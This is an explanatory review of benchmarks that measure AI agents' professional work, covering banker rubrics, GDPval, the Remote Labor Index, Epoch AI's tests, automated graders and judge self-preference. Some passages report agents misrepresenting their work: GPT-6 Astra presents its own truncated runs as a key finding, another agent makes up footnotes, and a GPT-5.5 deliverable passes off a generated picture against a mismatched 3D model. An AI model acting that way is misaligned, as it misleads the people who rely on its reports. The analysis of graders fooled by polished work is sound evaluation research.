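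relative risk = share acceptable at or above the threshold ÷ share acceptable below it.

The best threshold was 80. Files at or above it were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as files below it, a ratio called the relative risk. Among files that several bankers had rated, a second banker was 3.68 times as likely to find a file acceptable when the first did as when the first did not. Lau and colleagues conclude that the threshold predicts a banker's opinion nearly as well as another banker's opinion does.

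That is a modest achievement, because the bankers often disagreed. When one banker gave a file one of the better ratings, the other agreed well under half the time. The team also chose the threshold and calculated its relative risk from the same ratings, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Calculating the relative risk from a new set of ratings would give a fairer figure.

A ratio also doesn't determine the actual shares. If 10% of the files below 80 are acceptable, then 33.5% of those above it are, and two-thirds of the files that pass need more than light edits. If the lower share is 25%, the upper one is 84%.

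The threshold could also reject many good files. Of every 100 files from GPT-5.4, 16 score above 80 and 84 score below. If the ratio of 3.35 holds for them, the proportion of acceptable files above the threshold to those below it is 16 × 3.35 to 84, or about 54 to 84, so around 60% of the acceptable files would fail. The pass rate is more useful for comparing models than for deciding which files a bank should keep.

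### When bankers prefer the file with the lower score

Lau and colleagues also checked the scores against bankers' direct choices. The bankers saw two AI deliverables for the same task, without knowing which model made each, and chose the better one on formatting, on accuracy and overall. The figures below leave out ties.

| Comparison | Average scores | Higher-scoring model preferred overall | On accuracy | On formatting |
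|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 (48 pairs) | 58.1 and 31.4 | 97.8% | 97.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (30 pairs) | 58.1 and 53.2 | 75.9% | 82.6% | 51.7% |

The bankers almost always preferred the model with the higher overall score when the gap between the models was wide, and did so about three times in four when it was narrow. With so few pairs, the true figure for narrow gaps could be roughly 58% to 88%. Because these percentages are based on each model's overall score, they are better evidence that the score ranks the models correctly than that it can pick the better of two particular files.

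Formatting explains some of the disagreement. Opus 4.6 had the best marks of any AI model for presentation, but most of the key values in its financial models were typed in rather than calculated with formulas. Many bankers later admitted that they had not checked for formulas in this exercise, so some may have chosen a well-formatted Opus workbook that they would have rejected after clicking on a few cells.

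An unaided preference is therefore a poor measure of quality. If a banker prefers the file with the lower score, the rubric may weight its criteria wrongly, or the banker may have missed something. But evaluators can't attribute every disagreement to oversight, because then no evidence could count against the rubric. They could show bankers the typed-in values and ask them to choose again. If most switched, the rubric would be closer to their considered standard than their first choice was. If most kept their first choice, the rubric would probably be giving formulas too much weight. Lau and colleagues don't report how many of the bankers would have chosen differently.

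The same problem may affect the threshold. The bankers who gave the 172 ratings also worked without a checklist. If they missed typed-in values, they will have rated some unusable workbooks as needing only light edits. That could be one reason so many files scoring above 80 contain a critical failure.

Unaided judgements are still worth collecting because managers in a hurry make them every day, and they help predict what people will accept. A careful rubric is a better guide to whether people will later regret accepting the work, for example when the client changes the purchase price.

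### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested agents on jobs its own staff do, so the people judging the work are also the people who would use it. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three of his tasks and counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result.

All three agents failed. One rebuilt the website for an economic model, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the official ones. Another wrote an article and received about forty comments over two rounds, but Ho still preferred to rewrite it from scratch. The third had to move a finished article into Epoch's newsletter and made up the footnotes.

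Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger test that followed in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research project design and research on AI data centres. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same context as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

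The graders used the standard Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

Hong and colleagues treat 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. Someone would still have to find and fix each mistake. The figure also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since the criteria they pass may be the easy ones.

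In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Its work might earn credit on a rubric for a clear question, working code and a tidy write-up, but it would mislead a reader who trusted the finding. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, where Epoch's designer made a simple one.

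Epoch's pass mark of 100% can't be compared directly with the bankers' 80, because the two rubrics list different things. Epoch's criteria describe what it requires of an employee, so missing any of them is a reason to send the work back. The bankers' rubrics also include optional improvements, and a good file can lack some of those. To interpret a pass mark, readers need to know whether the rubric lists only minimum requirements or everything that would make the work better.

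One task, making a basic chart, did pass. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate would be far too low for a merger model, but it is probably enough for a simple chart, which a person can check quickly and request again if it's wrong.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's work. None met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A model can therefore top a general ranking and still produce work that Epoch would send back.

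## Comparing an agent's work with a professional's

When an expert compares an agent's deliverable with a professional's, the professional's version is the standard, so nobody has to predict every way the work could go wrong.

In late 2025, the two main evaluations of this kind produced very different results for models of the same generation. The best model matched or beat the professional in nearly half of the comparisons in *GDPval*, but no agent did so on more than 2.5% of projects in the *Remote Labor Index*.

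### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to sample office work across the US economy. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay. That gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers.

Professionals then wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. These professionals needed at least four years' experience in the job and had 14 on average. Fewer than one in ten applicants passed the selection process, which included a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each professional based a task on their own work and supplied the request, any reference files and a finished deliverable. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Every task went through at least three human reviews.

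*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, summarises some of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The request comes with a price list, and the agent has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

Human experts graded only the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. A grader from the same occupation received the request and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranked them and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders could sometimes guess where a file came from, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally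 mentioned its own name.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first in 2025, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. The paper also describes this result as "just over half", which is inconsistent with the 47.6% figure. The win rate of OpenAI's models had risen quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5.

By February 2026 the highest score was 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. GPT-5.2 Pro reached it by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. The standard GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. The gap between the two models is three points if ties count as successes and ten points if they don't. Brand and Burnham count them as successes because some tasks leave little room to improve on a good human version.

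The graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgement as 1 if the grader preferred the agent's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement as 1 minus the gap between two graders' scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose by tossing coins. One expert's preference is therefore weak evidence about one file, though an average over nearly 2,000 comparisons is much steadier.

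### Why agents lost, and how badly

The most common reason Claude, Grok and Gemini lost was that they had not fully followed the request. Gemini and Grok often left out promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 was the best at following instructions and among the most accurate, and it lost mainly because of formatting. Claude Opus 4.1, which did best overall, was strongest on layout and appearance.

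Formatting noticeably affected GPT-5's results. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The team instructed it to convert its files to images, look at every page and fix any errors before handing them over. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five points. The instructions added no knowledge of law or nursing, but they did ask for less wordy text and a check against the request, so formatting may not explain the whole gain.

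A deliverable that loses to a professional's may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues took a set of GPT-5's losing deliverables and asked other experts how serious the faults were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category for faults such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better than the professional's. In the rest, nearly half of the total, the expert found it acceptable but weaker.

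This matters for the paper's estimate of how much time GPT-5 saves. Suppose a professional asks GPT-5 for the file, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *w* the win rate and *H* the time a professional needs. On the graded tasks *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* 109, and GPT-5 needed about 4.5. With a win rate of 39%, the total is about 360 minutes, so the professional saves only about 11% of the time. GPT-5 alone is 90 times as fast as a person, but reviewing and redoing its work uses up most of the advantage.

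The formula uses the win rate as the chance that the professional keeps the file. A professional who also kept acceptable but weaker files would save more time. The formula also leaves out catastrophic mistakes that the professional misses in review. The harm from one such mistake could easily outweigh the hour or so saved on each task.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues asked their evaluators a question closer to whether the work would be accepted. Their index has 240 projects, most of them jobs freelancers had already done for paying clients. The team hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work, at an average of $41 each. The original projects had cost $633 and taken 29 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less.

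The work is mostly visual or audio. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover. The agent receives the client's brief and input files and has to finish without asking questions.

The team tried project-specific rubrics first and gave them up. A deliverable could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, where it is hard to write down what makes a logo or an animation good. Evaluators now compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and choose one of three ratings:

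1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the conditions for a 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's.

The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent gets a 2 or a 3, by majority vote of three evaluators.

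The scale has no obvious place for work that is weaker than the freelancer's but still acceptable. Nearly half of GPT-5's losing files on GDPval were of this kind, so such work could become common as agents improve. The instructions help when the freelancer's work has small flaws, because evaluators must forgive similar flaws in the agent's. They don't cover cases where the freelancer did more than the client needed.

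The evaluators also know which deliverable came from an AI and are trained to spot typical AI faults, such as unreadable text inside images, so they may notice faults in an agent's work that they would miss in a person's. Clients who know they are buying AI work would probably look for the same faults, but the comparison is a less pure test of quality than GDPval's.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, mostly because agents rarely succeeded. If two evaluators each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables, they would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The follow-up checks by Mazeika and colleagues are better evidence that the grading was accurate. They rechecked every success by hand and regraded a random sample of 50 projects, in which they found no wrongly rejected deliverables.

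Rejecting the early deliverables was easy. Evaluators spent 11.4 minutes on average and could stop as soon as they found a critical flaw. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. About 18% of deliverables had corrupt, empty or unusable files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality, and some had more than one of these problems. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation to take longer, and evaluators to agree less often, as the flaws become less obvious.

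The choice of projects explains part of the gap between the two benchmarks. GDPval consists largely of research and writing. Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of the Remote Labor Index because AI could already do many of those projects, so the 2.5% covers only the other categories and would have been higher with writing included. On GDPval, agents did worse on tasks that take people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index the time a person needed made little difference. For example, a current model can write code in minutes that would take a person hours, but still fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

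### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best automation rate rose about sixteenfold between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate | Known set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | At most $30 per project |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent software for office work |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Claude Code, 24 hours, $150 per project, a reviewing agent |
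| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | High effort setting |

The agents' working conditions changed along with the models. At first, models ran in the team's own software and had an hour per project and few relevant applications. The July results come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the company Scale AI. By then, each model worked in its developer's own coding agent, with a tool for controlling the screen and a Linux desktop that had more than 30 professional applications. It had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when a project needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

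A second AI agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would. It opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The first agent kept revising until the reviewer accepted the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improved results, since agents tend to overrate their own work, but gives no figure.

Nobody has published a test that separates the effects of these changes. The simplest would be to run an older model, such as Opus 4.6, under the July conditions. A few comparisons give some idea of the effects. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two kinds of agent software and got 1.7% with one and 0.8% with the other. The software alone doubled the rate, but only from two projects to four. Brand and Burnham report that the team had already lengthened the time limit and installed more software before testing Claude Opus 4.5.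 More time and better tools evidently didn't help that model much, since Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists it at just 3.75%.

Comparisons within one round of testing are more informative. In July, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% with the same budget. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of reviewing agent, although its larger budget may have helped. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, an early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test.

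Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to the date on its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table in *Claude Fable 5.2* puts the model at 41.3%, against 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The table doesn't list the agent software, the budget or who graded the work, so some of the rise since July may come from changes in the conditions. If Anthropic tested its own models in the same way, the rise from about 43 projects for Fable 5.1 to 99 for Fable 5.2 is good evidence of a better model. More effort probably doesn't explain the rise, because Anthropic ran the other models at their highest effort setting and Fable 5.2 at a lower one.

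Small differences between models mean little here. The half-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a single project. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a margin of error of about six points either way, not counting any grading mistakes.

### Elo ratings

In October 2025 the automation rate barely distinguished the agents, since the best had completed six projects and the worst two. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare two agents' deliverables for the same project. Evaluators chose the deliverable that was closer to acceptable if at least one had failed, and the one with the higher overall quality if both had succeeded.

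They turned the results into *Elo ratings*, a system that comes from chess. Each agent gets a number, and the difference between two agents' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. If agent A's rating is *D* points above agent B's, A's expected score is

*E* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, and 1 ÷ 1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger agent should therefore score about 76%. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

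Mazeika and colleagues calculated all the ratings together, choosing the numbers that best fitted all the comparisons, whereas chess federations update a player's rating after each game. This method can rank many agents without comparing every pair on every project. They compared each pair on at least 10 projects, and typically on about 25.

Only differences between ratings matter, so the team anchored the scale by setting the human professionals at 1,000. Manus got 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. That 98-point lead gives Manus an expected score of about 64% against Gemini, even though both agents almost always failed. An agent can therefore be rated well above another and still produce work that no client would buy.

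Giving each agent one number is also a simplification, because an agent may make better slides than its rival but worse spreadsheets, and its expected score then depends on the mix of tasks. The evaluators were also less consistent here. When choosing between the first agent, the second and a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had guessed. They picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most of their disagreements were about whether a difference was big enough to matter.

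### Comparison or rubric

Comparing an agent's work directly with a professional's can catch faults that nobody thought to include in a rubric. In one architecture project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and delivered it with a crude, untextured 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. If a rubric had required a realistic picture and a 3D model, an evaluator might have given credit for both. An evaluator who opened the model next to the architect's would see that the picture hadn't been made from it.

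The evaluator still has to open the file, and many of the bankers in Lau and colleagues' study didn't check for formulas when they compared workbooks. Brand and Burnham worry that experts grading for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index may also judge by appearance, because neither project explains in much detail how it gets them to judge as a paying customer would. A grader can fairly mark down a PDF full of black squares, but a grader in a hurry will give polish too much weight because it takes seconds to see, while a wrong assumption can take an hour to find.

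Rubrics and comparisons can rank the same models differently. Anthropic lists both kinds of score for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 have almost the same rubric score, 61.8% and 61.2%, but Opus leads by 189 Elo points in the comparisons, which corresponds to an expected score of about 75% against Gemini. Opus's work may have qualities the rubric leaves out, or it may just be better presented. Asking the graders for their reasons would help distinguish these explanations.

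The result also depends on how hard one professional worked. A freelancer paid $50 for a logo may have spent an hour on it, and an agent can match that logo more easily than one a studio spent a week on. A professional's work can also go out of date. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a newer model can look up what happened. Having several professionals do each task would show how much the result depends on whose work is used, but it would cost several times as much.

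A win doesn't show that the agent's work is good enough, because both versions may be bad. This is more of a problem for GDPval, whose graders only rank the files, than for the Remote Labor Index. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's time estimates ignore the possibility that the professional's version is also unsatisfactory. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, and for most projects a real client had paid for the professional's version. But the client they imagine may be easier or harder to please than the one who commissioned the work.

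A firm deciding whether to use an agent would probably do best to ask graders separately which version is better and whether they would use the agent's version as it is. The firm needs the second answer, but the comparison helps graders who aren't sure how good the work could be. A short checklist would still help them catch errors that are easy to miss in a polished file.

### Self-contained tasks and whole jobs

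The tasks in both benchmarks are more self-contained than real jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that the agent gets one request with all the material it needs and hands over one set of files. An employee has to find out what a manager wants, locate the right files among many irrelevant ones, follow company policy and respond to comments. Freelance projects are closer to the benchmark tasks because they usually come with less background, though freelancers also talk to their clients.

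Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this difference. They cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Their graders had rated 89% of the original requests as well specified.

The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects, but when Hong tried it on Epoch AI's own work in the same month, it didn't meet the standard for an employee. Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would change professional jobs without replacing them. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results.

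## Automated graders and why their calibration goes out of date

Experts took more than an hour to make each comparison for GDPval, and grading with long rubrics takes even more work. In the main *BankerToolBench* test, nine models attempted each of 100 tasks three times, producing 2,700 sets of files. At about 150 criteria per set, grading them required roughly 405,000 marks. Lau and colleagues used an automated grader, which costs about 50 cents per set of files, or around $1,350 for the whole test. The saving is worthwhile only if the grader's marks match those of the bankers it replaces, and agreement on one generation of agents may not hold for the next.

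### How an automated grader marks a spreadsheet

The *BankerToolBench* grader is an AI agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash model. It works in the same environment as the agents it grades, with the same software and access to market data and company filings. It also gets a guide to the standards bankers learn in training, so it can apply conventions the rubric doesn't spell out.

For each criterion, the grader can write and run code to inspect the files before marking a pass or a fail. One criterion for a merger model requires earnings per share of about $2.70, $3.74 and $4.74 in the first three years, within five cents, which the grader can check by reading those cells. Another requires the agent to build a sensitivity table, which shows how a result changes with its assumptions, using Excel's data table feature or equivalent formulas. For this, the grader has to look at what each cell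 contains as well as the number it displays.

Some simpler graders first convert the workbook to plain text, which keeps the results but loses the formulas. Such a grader could not distinguish the frozen merger model from a working one. According to Lau and colleagues, the grader for *APEX-Agents* works this way.

The grader's developers tested it on 1,356 criteria that bankers had marked by hand across 13 tasks. Two bankers marked each criterion independently, and a third settled any disagreements. The grader matched the final marks on 88.2% of the criteria.

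Some of that agreement would happen by luck. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure that takes the luck out:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its overall pass rate but handed out the passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The grader's kappa is 0.76, which implies chance agreement of about 51%:

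(0.882 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.76.

The two bankers agreed with each other on 84.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.69. Comparing this with the grader's result slightly favors the grader, because the grader was measured against the settled marks and the bankers against each other. One banker matched the settled marks on 90.9% of the criteria and the other on 85.8%, but these figures favor the bankers, whose own marks helped decide the settled ones. By either measure, the grader did about as well as a banker on these tasks.

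The grader tends to be too lenient. It wrongly passed 18.6% of the criteria that the files didn't meet, but wrongly failed only about 7% of those they did. It was most lenient when judging whether the agent had followed instructions, wrongly passing 39.6% of the unmet criteria.

The effect on an agent's score depends on how good the work is. If the files really meet a share *p* of the criteria, and these error rates hold, the grader will report a share of

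0.933*p* + 0.186(1 − *p*).

An agent that meets 20% of the criteria would score about 34%, and one that meets 90% would score about 86%. The grader scores weak work too high and strong work slightly too low, but still ranks them correctly. An evaluator who knows both of the grader's error rates can calculate the true share from the reported one.

Lau and colleagues checked whether such errors could change their ranking. They ran 500 simulations, each changing marks at random at the error rates they had measured. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 came first and second every time, and only the third, fourth and fifth places changed. However, the simulations apply the same error rates to every model, so they can't show what happens if one model's mistakes are harder to spot than another's.

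### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues built the automated grader for GDPval on GPT-5 to compare an agent's deliverable with a professional's, as their human experts did. The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the grader exceeded chance by about three-quarters as much as the experts did.

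Patwardhan and colleagues chose not to use kappa because their graders could also call a tie. The usual form of kappa counts a tie and a win as a complete disagreement, even though they are closer to each other than a win and a loss are.

The grader and the experts agreed most about weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. They agreed less about OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that AI models favour their own answers.

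The paper doesn't consider the grader usable for 12 of the 220 public tasks. The grader has no internet access, can run only Python, and struggles with sounds other than speech, so it can't properly assess some software or music. The paper recommends human experts as the main grading method and doesn't regard the grader as a full substitute for them.

### A grader tuned on older agents

Neither of these tests shows what happens to a grader as agents improve, but the Center for AI Safety's work on the Remote Labor Index does. The Center built a grader that opens the agent's deliverable and the freelancer's in real applications, inspects them as a client would and decides whether the client would accept the agent's work.

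The Center tuned this grader on four older models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of these models' deliverables, and the Center set a single threshold so that the grader accepted about the same share. The Center then used the grader with the same threshold on two newer models.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the grader | Overestimate |
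|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Out of 240 projects, the grader accepted 43 from GPT-5.5, while people accepted 15, and it accepted 45 from Opus 4.8, while people accepted 20. The grader overestimated by about as much at other reasonable thresholds.

A worked example shows what must have changed. The Center doesn't report how many of the grader's acceptances were correct, so suppose the grader accepts 80% of the deliverables that people accept. Out of 1,000 deliverables from the older models, people would accept 33 and the grader about 30. About 26 of the grader's acceptances would be correct, and the other 4 would be among the 967 deliverables that people reject. Its false-acceptance rate, the share of unacceptable work that it accepts, would therefore be about 4 in 967,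 or 0.4%.

With Opus 4.8, the grader would correctly accept 16 of the 20 good deliverables. It accepted 45 in all, so the other 29 must be among the 220 that people rejected. That is a false-acceptance rate of about 13%, roughly thirty times as high.

The 80% figure is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The grader's false-acceptance rate on the older models was at most about 3%, even if every deliverable it accepted from them was bad. With Opus 4.8, it accepted at least 25 bad deliverables, a false-acceptance rate of about 11%, even if it also accepted all 20 good ones. The rate therefore more than tripled.

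One fixed correction therefore can't repair the grader. Correcting for the older models' error rates, as one could with the bankers' grader, changes the 18.8% for Opus 4.8 to about 23%, even further from the true 8.33%. Dividing by 2.3 gives the right answer for Opus 4.8, but the evaluator can only learn that number by having people grade Opus 4.8's work. That divisor would be wrong for the older models, and nobody knows what correction the next model will need.

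### Why newer work fools the grader

The Center for AI Safety attributes the failure to the grader's limited skill with professional software. In its example, GPT-5.5 submitted a bathroom picture that came from an image generator instead of the crude 3D model delivered with it. The picture alone looks like what the client asked for, so a grader has to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes to discover the mismatch. Agents still do this kind of work badly.

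The Center offers this as an illustration and doesn't report the grader's verdict on that project. But the explanation fits the first round of tests, where many deliverables had such obvious faults that a grader needed little skill to reject the work. As agents stop making such mistakes, more of the remaining faults are ones a grader can find only by using the software well.

The newer models also had a second AI agent review their work before they handed it over. Such a review tends to remove the faults that an AI reviewer can detect and leave the rest. An automated grader that misses similar faults would then find little wrong with the work. Grading the same models' work with and without the reviewing agent would show how much this matters.

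The grader did rank the models well. Its Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.90, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But the test covered only a few models, and the grader was lenient towards the ones that really were better, which exaggerated a true difference without reversing it. A new model that produced more polished files but was otherwise no better than its predecessors might benefit from the same leniency and rank above them.

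### Refining a grader against human scores

When a grader disagrees with people, evaluators can rewrite its instructions instead of adjusting its threshold. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trace2Eval* for software that coding agents had built from real users' requests. Their rubric has 11 dimensions graded 0, 1 or 2, such as whether the program runs and how easy the code is to read.

Two software developers first graded the same pieces of work independently and wrote down their reasons. The team clarified the rubric wherever the two had understood it differently, and repeated the grading until the two developers agreed well enough. A third developer then read both sets of grades and reasons, inspected the work and set the final grades.

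From then on, the human grades, the dimensions and their weights stayed fixed. The team gave the automated grader the human rubric, found that its grades didn't match the human ones well enough, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Human developers could judge from experience whether a defect was serious, but the grader needed instructions on what evidence to collect, where one grade ended and the next began, and how to avoid penalising one defect twice. For example, the instructions on robustness tell it to check whether a program that catches an error does something useful or just hides it.

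If a team does not settle the human grades first, it could improve agreement between the human and automated grades by moving the human standard towards the grader's. Shi and colleagues had already settled the human grades, so they could change only the grader.

The results, on 56 pieces of work, look very different depending on the measure.

| Agreement with the final human grades | Automated grader | Average of the two developers |
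|---|---|---|
| Usable or not (a grade of 0 against 1 or 2) | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Within one grade | 97.5% | 95.2% |
| Cohen's kappa on the exact grade | 0.17 | 0.54 |

The grader seems as good as a person on the first two measures, but both are easy to score well on. If nearly all the work is usable, a grader that calls everything usable will be right nearly every time. A grader that always gives a 1 can never be more than one grade out. On robustness, the automated grader was always within one grade of the human answer, yet its kappa was zero.

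The table somewhat favors the developers, because the third developer saw their grades before setting the final ones. Without that advantage, the two developers had a kappa of 0.34 with each other, and the grader's kappa with them averaged 0.14. The grader's kappa was close to the developers' on software architecture, but on whether the program ran properly it was 0.29, compared with 0.76 for the developers.

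The method therefore produced a grader that can pick out unusable work but is poor at telling adequate work from good. The comparison also appears to use the same work that guided the refinement of the instructions, so agreement on new work could be lower. Refined instructions can go out of date just as a threshold can, because they cover the disagreements that came up on one set of deliverables. Work from a new generation of agents will lead to other disagreements, and someone has to grade some of that work by hand to find them.

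### Graders that favour their own family

Even an up-to-date grader may favour some models, including itself. Counting how often a grader prefers its own answers confuses bias with quality, since a good model should often prefer its own. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the grade a model gives its own answer with the grades other models give the same answer.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured how much eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen favour their own answers. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models placed the same answer. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 had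 a bias of 0.97 places. It ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but most of that was deserved, because the other models usually ranked its answers first too.

Telling the graders who wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. Removing the rubric made almost no difference. The graders seem to respond to something in the answers themselves, such as their style or the kind of evidence they cite. This isn't necessarily an error, since a model that favors cautious advice will both write it and rank it highly. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so Ansari and colleagues can show that the models' preferences differ but not which preferences are right.

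Criteria that a computer can check leave less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared their judgments with the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's. This could be partly because GPT-5's mistakes are subtle. Among cases of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and to zero in the easiest.

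The bias isn't universal. On simple instructions such as "no commas", it was statistically clear for only two of the 12 models. On a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by people, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points too many out of 100 and the small Gemma 4B gave itself nearly 11 too many, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for their own family. These medical results were measured against a majority vote of five models, not a doctor's grades.

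Graders can also favour answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models, and no model graded its own answers. Models still got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from graders in their own family than from other graders. Answers from the same family were also much more predictable to the grader, and adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. Graders may therefore favour familiar text, although the study can't prove that this is the cause.

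These experiments used chat answers and short programs, so they don't show how large the bias is for a slide deck or a merger model. They are still a reason to be cautious about some published scores. The *BankerToolBench* grader is a Gemini model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished just 0.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. The *Trace2Eval* grader is a GLM model, as are two of the models it scored. MiniMax also used its own model as the grader, although a bias as large as Pombal and colleagues found would explain only part of M3's lead over GPT-5.4.

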